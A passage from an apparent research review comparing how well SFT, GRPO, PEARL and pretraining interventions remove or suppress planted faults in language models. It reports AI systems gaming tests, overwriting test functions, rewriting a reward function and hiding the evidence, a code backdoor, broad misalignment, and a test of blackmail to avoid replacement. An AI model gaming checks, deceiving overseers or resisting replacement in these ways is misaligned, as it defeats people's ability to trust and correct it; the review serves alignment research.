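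The advantage of GRPO alone on broad misalignment is uncertain. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the study by He, Jiang and colleagues, reported 0.75% for SFT followed by GRPO, based on one run. The average over three runs was 3.2%. The 0.25% for GRPO alone is unchanged from the draft, so it probably also comes from a single run.

Gradient ascent was unreliable on both behaviours. In the draft's results, it left the hint-following GPT-OSS-20B with a 46% exploit rate. Against broad misalignment, it worked fairly well when applied to the insecure code (4.3%) but not at all when applied to the model's own misaligned answers (32%).

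PEARL also preserved ability best. On questions without hints, Qwen3-4B answered 49.7% correctly after PEARL, 47.4% after SFT, 40.8% after SFT and GRPO, and 25.1% after GRPO alone. The broadly misaligned GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.3% on such questions after PEARL, close to the original model's 55.2%. SFT lowered its accuracy more than PEARL did.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and graded the test, so the low misalignment rates could have meant only that the model had learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores well. To check this, He and colleagues had three other models grade the answers, and these also rated at most 0.5% as misaligned after SFT and PEARL. However, the eight test questions contain no hint of programming, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such hints can bring out misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss.

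### Bringing the behaviours back

To test relearning, He and colleagues trained the suppressed models on the data that had produced each fault. For broad misalignment, they also gave this training to a control, the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned:

| Model before relearning | Misaligned at the start | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
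| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Self-recognition training | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| SFT on safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the realigned models became misaligned much more slowly than the original, and none did so appreciably faster. The SFT model looks well protected compared with the control, although He and colleagues describe SFT suppression as fragile because misalignment rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

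That protection could hide a trace of the earlier misalignment, since the original model had not been trained on the 500 safe answers. A better control would be an original model trained on those answers too. The self-recognition model partly avoids this problem, because it was trained only to identify which of two news summaries it had written. It relearned misalignment almost exactly as fast as the original model learned it. However, its recovery had been incomplete, with an average alignment score of 63 out of 100 compared with the original's 83. These results suggest that the generalised behaviour left little or no saving in relearning, though a test with matched safety training could still find one.

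Wang and colleagues had realigned GPT-4o with secure code, and the same remedy was among the weaker ones here, even with 6,000 examples.

The ranking of GRPO and SFT also depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, both kept misalignment near or below 2% through 30,000 insecure-code examples, while the original model reached 13% to 14%.

In GPT-OSS-20B, training on 500 examples of hint-following after it had been suppressed raised the exploit rate only to between 6% and 10%. After 2,000 examples, the rate was about 36% in the models where SFT or GRPO had suppressed the behaviour, and 22% in the model where PEARL had. In Qwen3-4B, suppression with SFT held up better than suppression with PEARL after 2,000 examples.

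These rates are much higher than the SFT model's 7.2% misalignment after 2,000 insecure-code examples, but they do not show that the planted behaviour returns more easily. The hint-following examples demonstrated the behaviour that the test measured, while insecure code produces broad misalignment only indirectly. Even the never-misaligned model reached only 13.3% after training on the same code. The PEARL model's exploit rate after 2,000 examples was also still below the original GPT-OSS-20B's, which was 26% in one evaluation and 33% in another.

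#### What makes suppression last

Low misbehaviour immediately after training did not always last. A supervised version of PEARL, tested by He and colleagues, trained the model on a fixed correction after each bad beginning instead of having it write its own continuation. This reduced broad misalignment to 1.6%, but training on 18,000 insecure-code examples brought the rate back up to 12.5%. PEARL's durability therefore seems to require both the bad beginnings and the model's own attempts to recover from them.

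PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO. In a comparison by He and colleagues, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 3.2% with ordinary GRPO, 1.5% with GRPO given as many answers as PEARL, and 0.12% with PEARL. The extra answers therefore explain only part of PEARL's advantage.

#### Unrelated training

He and colleagues also trained the suppressed models on 6,000 mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions. Broad misalignment did not return, and in the SFT model it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the SFT model, from 6.6% to 12.4% in the GRPO model and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model.

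The models may have been drifting back towards their original habits, as the theory of elasticity predicts, so these results don't necessarily mean that suppression was less durable for the planted behaviour. The original GPT-OSS-20B often followed hints and almost never gave misaligned answers, so a partial return to those habits would raise its rate of following hints and leave its rate of misaligned answers low. Qwen3-4B fits this explanation less well, because it originally followed hints 20% of the time, yet the same training left its exploit rate at 4% to 5%.

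### When a planted behaviour almost never varies

An earlier technical report from the same project found RL much less effective. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints in at least 98% of cases. SFT then reduced this planted behaviour by 83% on average. RL reduced it by 13% on average, but most runs either had almost no effect or removed at least half of it. In the failed runs, every answer to a given question followed the hint, so RL had no signal to learn from.

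The failures on GPT-OSS-20B fit the argument that RL has difficulty removing a behaviour that a model shows consistently. GRPO did not reduce the exploit rate when it started at about 98%, whereas in the November study it cut the rate from 70.3% to 6.6%.

DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also failed in eight of nine conditions, for a related reason. Its loss depends on how much training raises the good answer's probability relative to the bad one's, which can improve greatly while the bad answer remains almost certain. If the good answer starts with a probability of one in 100 million and becomes 10,000 times more likely, it still appears only once in 10,000 answers. A very consistent behaviour can therefore resist removal even when the training data include good answers.

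Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, isolated the effect of consistency better by varying only the length of SFT before GRPO. They trained models to write programs, so the aim was to strengthen an ability rather than remove a fault. With longer SFT, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's outputs became less varied and GRPO worked less well. The best share of problems it could solve within ten attempts fell from 81% to 48%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept enough variety and improved under GRPO at every length of SFT. The amount of SFT can thus determine whether RL works, even when the origin stays the same.

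#### The failure on Qwen3-4B

Starting consistency does not explain why GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B in the November study. That model's exploit rate was 72%, almost the same as that of GPT-OSS-20B, on which GRPO succeeded. The share of right answers to hinted questions is a better guide to the training signal than the exploit rate. He and colleagues reported a share of 10% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for GPT-OSS-20B. If the chance of a right answer were the same on every question, about a third of Qwen3-4B's groups of four and nearly half of GPT-OSS-20B's would contain one. Both models should therefore have received some useful signal.

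GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions without hints from about 47% to 25%, so the training signal was not completely absent. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to too little variation among the sampled answers. The reward may also have contributed. Suppose three answers follow the hint and earn −1, and the fourth is wrong in another way and earns −0.2. The group's average is −0.8, so GRPO makes the fourth answer more likely even though it is wrong. PEARL discards such answers to avoid this problem. Its success on Qwen3-4B may therefore be due to the different reward as well as the bad beginnings.

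The number of prompts can matter too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The 30-prompt run used each prompt about 80 times, and only a few prompts kept giving a training signal. Having too few prompts is unlikely to have caused the failure on Qwen3-4B, where training made less than one full pass through 1,000 questions.

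#### Other changes between the two studies

The technical report and the November study differ in more than starting consistency. The models in the technical report almost never mentioned the hint they were following, while those in the November study learned to acknowledge it openly in their reasoning. The technical report also used easier questions, and its RL included a KL penalty that kept the model near its faulty starting point. The November hint-following experiments had no such penalty.

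The two studies also found very different behaviour in the original GPT-OSS-20B. In the technical report, the model followed hints in grading code 91.5% of the time before any planting. Planting raised this to 98.5%, and SFT then reduced it to 9.5%. Llama-3.2-3B originally followed such hints only 25% of the time, so most of its hint-following was planted, and SFT reduced it from 100% to about 7%. Targeted SFT thus suppressed the behaviour about as well in a model that mostly had it already as in one that mostly acquired it through planting.

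### Two planted behaviours in one model

Removal training aimed at one fault can also affect another. The draft by He and colleagues describes a model with both hint-following and the exploitable-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. They trained all of the model's weights against one fault, then tested it for both. Each RL run began with a short round of SFT because the backdoor appeared in every answer.

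| Training | Hint-following | Exploitable code | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no planted faults | 20.3% | 45.5% | 53.7% |
| Both faults planted | 89.9% | 100% | 20.4% |
| SFT against hint-following | 0.8% | 86.0% | 48.9% |
| SFT against the backdoor | 88.2% | 36.5% | 21.9% |
| GRPO against hint-following | 2.4% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO against the backdoor | 4.4% | 40.5% | 45.1% |

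SFT mainly suppressed the fault it targeted, while GRPO suppressed both faults, and PEARL gave similar results. This is surprising given the earlier finding that RL disturbs a model's other behaviours less than SFT does. Training with GRPO against the backdoor also restored most of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even though the training did not include them. It seems to have reversed the effects of planting the backdoor more generally, but it is unclear why.

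Most of this transfer disappeared when the researchers used LoRA for the removal training. With LoRA, GRPO against hint-following left the rate of exploitable code at 89.5%. These are single runs, but they show that two faults planted in the same model can appear separate or closely linked, depending on the removal method and the weights it can change.

### The limits of the comparison

Both behaviours in the November study came from SFT, with LoRAs of the same rank and three passes through the data. The study therefore contains no evidence about behaviours learned from reward or pretraining. It compares a demonstrated behaviour with a generalised one, and those differ in several other ways:

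| | Hint-following | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hint in the prompt | No specific cue |
| Examples that caused it | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Corrective data | 1,000 targeted questions | 500 general questions |
| Starting rate in GPT-OSS-20B | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| GRPO group size | 4 | 8 |
| GRPO reward | Three fixed values | A graded score |

The larger groups, graded reward and lower starting rate all make it easier for GRPO to find differences between answers. If 30% of answers misbehave on every prompt, fewer than one in 10,000 groups of eight answers will consist entirely of misbehaviour. So GRPO's success against broad misalignment may have nothing to do with the fact that the misalignment arose through generalisation.

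The difference in corrective data may matter less than it appears, because hint-following can also fade without targeted examples. After GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, training on the 6,000 unrelated mathematics and programming problems lowered its exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. GRPO had already damaged that model, so an intact one might respond differently. But the technical report describes a similar effect in models on which DPO had failed. Ordinary SFT reduced their hint-following from 89% to 36%, compared with 28% to 30% in models that received the same SFT but had never had the fault. General data can therefore easily suppress some behaviours that did not arise through generalisation. Researchers could test the difference directly by training an intact hint-following model on the 500 safe answers used against broad misalignment.

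## Behaviours learned from reward: what the experiments show

A model can learn a behaviour from reward without a demonstration, but it has to produce the behaviour at least once. If 1% of a model's answers to programming problems tamper with the tests, about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one that does, and GRPO will reinforce those answers wherever they score above their group's average.

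In the simple model of RL used earlier, the push towards the exploit is p(1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the probability of the exploit and q is the share of honest answers that earn full reward. When honest answers never succeed, the exploit takes 13 units of time to reach 50% from a starting rate of 10%, 108 units from 1%, and about 1,000 from 0.1%. When 90% of honest answers succeed, it takes ten times as long. Whether reward produces a fault in a reasonable time therefore depends heavily on how often the model used the exploit before RL and how well it can do the task honestly.

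### From a failed exploit to a working one

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, overwrite the function that tested their code. The prompts never suggested this, but the models tried it in many answers from the first step of GRPO. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the model's own code could not pass. After about ten steps, the models mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, which were usually too hard for them. From about step 25 they went back to tampering, now with tests that printed a message and checked nothing. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

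On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama solved fewer of them and did return to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating came back, as the formula predicts when q falls. Nobody had demonstrated the exploit, but a crude version of it was present before RL began, and reward selected the variant that worked.

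A larger model took longer to start cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could cheat the tests in three ways, including by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its cheating rate rose to about 65%.

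At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked it to assess them. At around step 103, it began to explain how the exploits worked, about 60 steps before it began cheating often. At step 40, it treated the solutions as correct in 82% of its assessments. By step 200, it acknowledged in 74% of its assessments that they were wrong.

### The supervised ancestor of a reward-learned behaviour

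*Countdown-Code* (March 2026) shows that RL can amplify even a slight tendency to cheat learned through imitation. Its 7B model cheated on almost no puzzles after being trained to imitate o4-mini's solutions, but on 96% after RL. O4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not solve a puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues accidentally included cheating examples in the data because they followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the tests.

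In a run with the same SFT and RL but without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The 7B model's cheating therefore depended on the demonstrations. A test between SFT and RL would have found almost none of it, so a developer who saw it appear during RL would naturally blame the reward.

Demonstrations of cheating did not always teach a model to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated data and never learned to cheat. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of cases after training on the full dataset, which contained about 190 cheating examples among 15,600 (1.2%). In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, 100 of them cheating (5%), it eventually cheated in about 80% of cases. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

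The trained model can also cheat in ways that neither the demonstrations nor the reward covered. Khalifa and colleagues tested the 7B model on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated was 3% for the original model and 38% after RL. The model wrote the expected answers directly into its code, whereas in the puzzles it had overwritten the test. Demonstration, reward and generalisation all contributed to this behaviour, so if it proved hard to remove, we could not attribute that to reward alone.

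### Correcting the reward

The most direct remedy is to continue RL with a reward that no longer reinforces cheating. Beigi and colleagues did this at step 180, when their 14B model was cheating in 40% of its answers. With the complete tests as the reward, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Such a quick fall is expected under the argument from consistency, since the model was far from cheating every time.

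After 80 steps of training with correct reward, the researchers restored the flawed tests. Cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate. Correct reward seems to have suppressed the cheating without removing it.

This comparison probably overstates how much the model retained from its earlier training. The repaired model still cheated 3% of the time when the flawed tests returned, and the original model may have started much lower. In the simple model of RL, rising from 3% to 25% takes about 34 units of time, and rising from 0.4% takes about 255. If the original model's rate was 0.4%, the difference in starting rates alone would account for the whole 7.5-fold speed-up. The repaired model also had 260 more steps of programming practice. A better control would be a model trained on the complete tests from the beginning until it reached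 the same 3% rate, then switched to the flawed tests.

Beigi and colleagues found another sign that the behaviour had left a trace. Throughout the 80 steps of correct reward, the model remained as able as before to assess the cheating solutions and explain why the tests accepted them. That ability makes relearning easier, but a good code reviewer needs it too. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers, the ability faded almost to its original level within 70 steps, and cheating fell to between 4% and 7%. They did not report training that model on the flawed tests again, which would have shown whether losing the ability slows relearning.

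Partial correction worked badly because the model switched to whichever exploit remained. When the researchers blocked two of the three exploits, the model was using the third in 49% to 61% of all answers after 60 steps, depending on which one they had left open. A developer who measured only the blocked exploits would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

### Repairs that target something else, or only part of the fault

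Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether correcting mild forms of reward hacking also removes serious ones. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model from the Claude 2 generation in a series of environments. In the first environment, it earned reward by telling users what they wanted to hear, and in a later one, by marking tasks on a checklist as done when it had not done them. In the last, it could rewrite its own reward function and hide the evidence.

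Co-author Evan Hubinger and his interviewer recalled on AXRP that training in the early environments raised the rate of false checklists from zero to more than 40%. The trained model rewrote the reward and covered this up in only five of 10,000 trials, but the researchers found no such cases in up to about 100,000 trials of a model without the earlier training.

The researchers then retrained the final model to behave well in the early environments. This roughly halved some of the later forms of reward hacking, though the effect varied between environments, and eliminated none. Hubinger called the intervention mostly ineffective but agreed with the interviewer that several such measures together might achieve more. He did not describe any test of whether the remaining behaviour increased again with further training. Because the retraining never covered the later environments, the result is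 better evidence of how far a correction spreads to other environments than of how firmly reward had fixed the behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, repaired faults that models had learned from flawed preference models. One model had become too cautious and another too long-winded, and in a third, synthetic case the reward had drifted away from true quality. The method has three steps:

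1. Compare answers from before and after RL, and train a network to score the difference. This network approximates the reward that the model was trained on.
2. Split the score into interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, and use known bad examples to find the features that reward the fault.
3. Train the model again with those features removed from the reward, penalised or limited, or fine-tune it on its own best answers.

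| Repair | Harmless requests refused | Answers both longer and worse than an alternative | Gap between flawed and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 42% | 1.86 |
| RL, bad features removed | 10.8% | 21% | 0.62 |
| RL, bad features penalised | 8.2% | 16% | 0.41 |
| RL, bad features limited | 8.8% | 15% | 0.45 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | 11.5% | 24% | 0.71 |

The over-cautious model refused harmful requests slightly more often after the repairs, in 90.2% to 91.2% of cases compared with 89.8% before.

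SFT performed worst of the four repairs on every measure in the table, but used about half as much compute. It could work because the faulty models still gave many good answers to choose from. The faults shrank by 43% to 78%, depending on the measure and the repair, but none disappeared entirely. Without the same measurements from before RL, it is unclear how much of the remaining 8% of needless refusals came from the reward. The method also needs a few hundred examples of the fault, so someone must already know what to look for. The comparison measured the models straight after repair, so it shows that the repairs suppressed the faults, but not whether the effect lasts.

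In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained reasoning models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. These models had already gone through both SFT and RL, so even very successful training would be weak evidence about how easily behaviours learned from reward can be removed.

### Broad misalignment from reward

Reward can also produce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, and a version without safety training became considerably more misaligned. In the SFT experiments on GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because RL trains on the model's own answers.

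A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written demonstration, yet rewarding cheating was enough to cause wider misalignment. To the researchers, this suggests that the model already had a representation of a misaligned character. Some of the trained models mentioned such a character in their reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread from rewarded cheating to wider misalignment in an open environment.

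Wang and colleagues reported the rapid realignment described earlier only for GPT-4o after SFT, not for the o3-mini models, so their work does not show that misalignment learned from reward disappears as quickly.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of an RL run to rewarding traits such as honesty and caution. After fine-tuning on unsafe medical answers, the resulting model stayed better aligned than a baseline. But the comparison did not include a model that had learned the same traits from demonstrations, and the researchers say the source of the effect needs further work.

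### RL and SFT followed by the same later training

None of these experiments trained the same fault to equal strength in two models, one with RL and the other with SFT, and then gave both models the same later training. Two studies come close, in different ways.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, taught four models to answer harmful questions, either by SFT or by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then realigned two of the misaligned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the same set of methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these methods reduced harmful answers about equally whether the misalignment came from SFT with LoRA or from ORPO, a preference method. But ORPO had produced stronger misalignment to begin with, and it trains the model on fixed answers, so it is not RL on the model's own output.

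*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) compared real RL with SFT, though the learned behaviour was a skill. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned an arithmetic search task through RL. A second copy learned it through SFT by imitating 6,400 of the first copy's solutions, seeing each about once. Both then trained for 20 updates on unrelated puzzles with bare answers, which discourages reasoning. When Sheikh started the reasoning for them, neither lost more than 4.2 points of accuracy.

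The RL model and its clone lost the habit of reasoning before answering at similar speeds. Half of the RL model's answers skipped the reasoning after 4.1 updates, and half of the clone's did after 5.0. Both models had also stayed very close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect of RL. These results fit the prediction that a behaviour copied from an RL model should be as durable as the original. The support is weak because the starting model held up equally well, so what survived may have been an ability it already had rather than anything RL added.

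Repetition made a much larger difference. Two other models imitated only 579 of the RL model's solutions, seeing each about eight times, and lost about 70 points in the same later training. Sheikh found the same pattern in competition mathematics:

| Training solutions | Before later training | After one pass of ordinary instructions | After 20 updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, each seen about eight times | 95.4% | 86.0% | 22.5% |
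| 4,480, each seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Same 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.2% |

A harsh round of instruction training cut the first model's score to 59.3%, but five updates on 160 reasoning examples recovered nearly all of the lost points. The instruction training had therefore suppressed the behaviour rather than removing it.

RL samples new answers at every step while SFT often reuses a fixed dataset, so a behaviour learned from demonstrations could look more fragile than one learned from reward only because the model had read the same texts many times. It is uncertain whether repetition has this effect on planted faults. When Sheikh taught a procedure that the starting model could not perform within the token limit, harsh later training erased it regardless of how often the model had seen each solution.

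## Behaviours from pretraining compared with behaviours from fine-tuning

Pretraining is the most expensive stage to study, because each change to the text requires training a new model from scratch. A few research groups have done this with small models, and others have varied midtraining, which costs much less. Most of these experiments train in good behaviour and then test whether ordinary training removes it. The results are also relevant to faults, although good behaviour and faults learned at the same stage may not be equally durable.

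### Models that read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The baseline model was trained on this text unaltered. For a second model, a keyword filter removed documents about AI or hostile non-human intelligence, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models were trained on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behaved badly.

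The synthetic documents included news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots, each built around a question from the test. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Of these, 1,503 had no matching documents.

All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. On the questions without matching documents, the rates were 7% and 31%, so the model had not just memorised answers.

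Tice and colleagues also trained versions that read the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it:

| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned before post-training | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0 | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| None, AI text filtered out | – | 0 | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% |
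| Good behaviour | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 42.6% |

The last column comes from tests with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it is safer to compare models within a column than across columns.

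The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests, while the test is about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The gap between 9% and 34% therefore shows that an effect of pretraining can survive a large amount of mostly untargeted training, but not how well it would survive training aimed at removing it.

#### Extra misaligned text, fewer misaligned answers

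The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout ended up 13 percentage points better than the baseline, while models given such documents only in midtraining or afterwards ended up about 9 points worse. This result fits much less well with the idea that behaviours from pretraining are simply harder to remove, which predicts that the first model would end up worse than the baseline.

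Part of the explanation may be that there was little extra misbehaviour to remove. Including documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining had raised the misbehaviour rate by only 6 points, and not at all on questions without matching documents. That could explain why the model did not end up worse than the baseline, but not why it ended up better.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model with a clear internal representation of misbehaviour could learn to avoid it from fewer examples. If so, it is puzzling that the documents had the opposite effect when they came later. Perhaps half a billion tokens were too few, or the model needed more ordinary training afterwards.

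Chance could also have contributed. Training one of these models takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, so there was one run per condition. The published error bars reflect only different wordings of the test. The models given synthetic documents late in training started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, while those given them throughout came from separate pretraining runs with the data in a different order. Differences between runs are therefore more likely to have affected the surprising comparison.

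The baseline also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment score of 50%. If a model answers a share b of questions by position and chooses the misaligned option on a share m of the rest, its score is b/2 + (1 − b)m. For example, if b = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the score is 29% instead of 20%. Position bias was fairly small in all the models, but it may have made the baseline look somewhat more misaligned than it was. That would exaggerate both the 25-point benefit of the good documents and the surprising benefit of the bad ones.

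The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also became substantially less misaligned before post-training began. This happened in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though such documents still made up 1% of its data. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, so the measurement taken before midtraining may have been less reliable. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the change and found no obvious error in their set-up.

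#### What lasted and what did not

After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained the models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them, whereas elasticity would predict a drift back towards their pretraining levels. The suppression of misbehaviour therefore lasted through further training on this kind of data. Nobody tried to restore the misbehaviour by training on examples of it, so it is unknown whether the model trained on text about bad behaviour would relearn it unusually fast.

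Other effects of the same documents were weaker or less durable. Before post-training, the models differed in how often they gave answers typical of Machiavellian or psychopathic people, but post-training removed most of these differences. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of these documents in a model about the size of o4-mini, with much more demanding later training. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second was trained on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and question answering. None received safety training, which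 could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

The documents had more effect on tests that resembled them more closely. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order after RL, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original work. The differences were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

In seven tests based on conversations or written scenarios, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the third. The choice of documents made little difference in five of the seven. Documents about good behaviour helped more in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while documents about bad behaviour helped more in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example by writing code for impossible tasks that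 invited cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may work by making alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples in RL. This is close to the explanation for the awkward result in the smaller models, and its appearance in a second set of experiments gives it some support. However, the two studies had different results on timing. Documents about bad behaviour helped the larger model on some tests even though it read them in midtraining, whereas midtraining on such documents did lasting harm to the smaller models. The studies used different tests and different later training, and either could explain the discrepancy.

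The lack of an effect on agentic tests is also weak evidence about durability. RL may have erased an effect present after midtraining, or the documents may never have changed how the model acts as an agent. In most of the tests, alignment improved during RL regardless of which documents the model was trained on.

### Safety text in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the training data on harmful subjects in general, not just AI. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. They used another model to rewrite harmful web pages so that the pages explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, or short texts on the ethics of the subject.

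They also inserted a tag into harmful text to mark it as potentially unsafe. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag. The tag therefore helps only if the developer uses this procedure.

Every model then received instruction training that included examples of refusal, after which they all complied with few harmful requests. The difference appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model pretrained on ordinary web text became nearly four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. The rates after this harmless training were:

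| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Refusals learned only in fine-tuning were easy to undo, while models also trained on refusals in pretraining kept more of their refusals. Leaving all harmful text out of pretraining made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise such text. In the experiments on text about AI, filtering instead lowered misalignment after post-training from 34% to 28%.

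Maini and colleagues tested stage more directly by introducing the tag either in pretraining or only in instruction training. After the mathematics training, the first model complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. Most of this 22-point gap comes from other differences in the pretraining text. The second model was pretrained on ordinary web text, while the first appears to have also been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics texts. Without any tags, compliance was 38.8% after pretraining on web text alone and 20.0% with the additional texts. The tag therefore lowered compliance by about 12 points when introduced in pretraining and about 9 points when introduced in instruction training, though the first drop is much larger as a proportion of the starting rate.

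#### When to start

If earlier training leaves more durable effects, safety text should work best when it is included from the first token. Members of the same team tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They introduced the altered text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on safe pages. All the models then had the same instruction training and the same fine-tuning on mathematics.

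The best starting point depended on how the models produced their answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models before the mathematics training, and starting after 20% gave the safest model afterwards. With the search procedure that uses tags, starting at the beginning was best. Sam and colleagues suggest that the tag needs as long as possible to become a reliable sign of harm, whereas refusals may become more deeply established once the model has a general grasp of language and the world.

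Models that started on safety text earlier were also trained on more of it in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more safety text did not consistently produce safer models, so timing must matter too. This rules out the possibility that more is always better, but there could still be an ideal amount. If safety text helps up to a point and then crowds out something else the model needs, starting at 20% could be best just because it supplies the right amount. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require training every model on the same number of safety tokens and varying only when they appear.

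### Midtraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning

In the July 2026 experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, later training undid up to 88% of an effect installed by SFT alone, but only up to 39% when midtraining had come first. This is the clearest case in which training at an earlier stage appears to make a behaviour harder to remove. Both models were versions of Qwen3-32B released with *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's method, a model is first trained on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of how it should behave, and then on example answers that follow the specification. Here the specification was a philosophy centred on impermanence.

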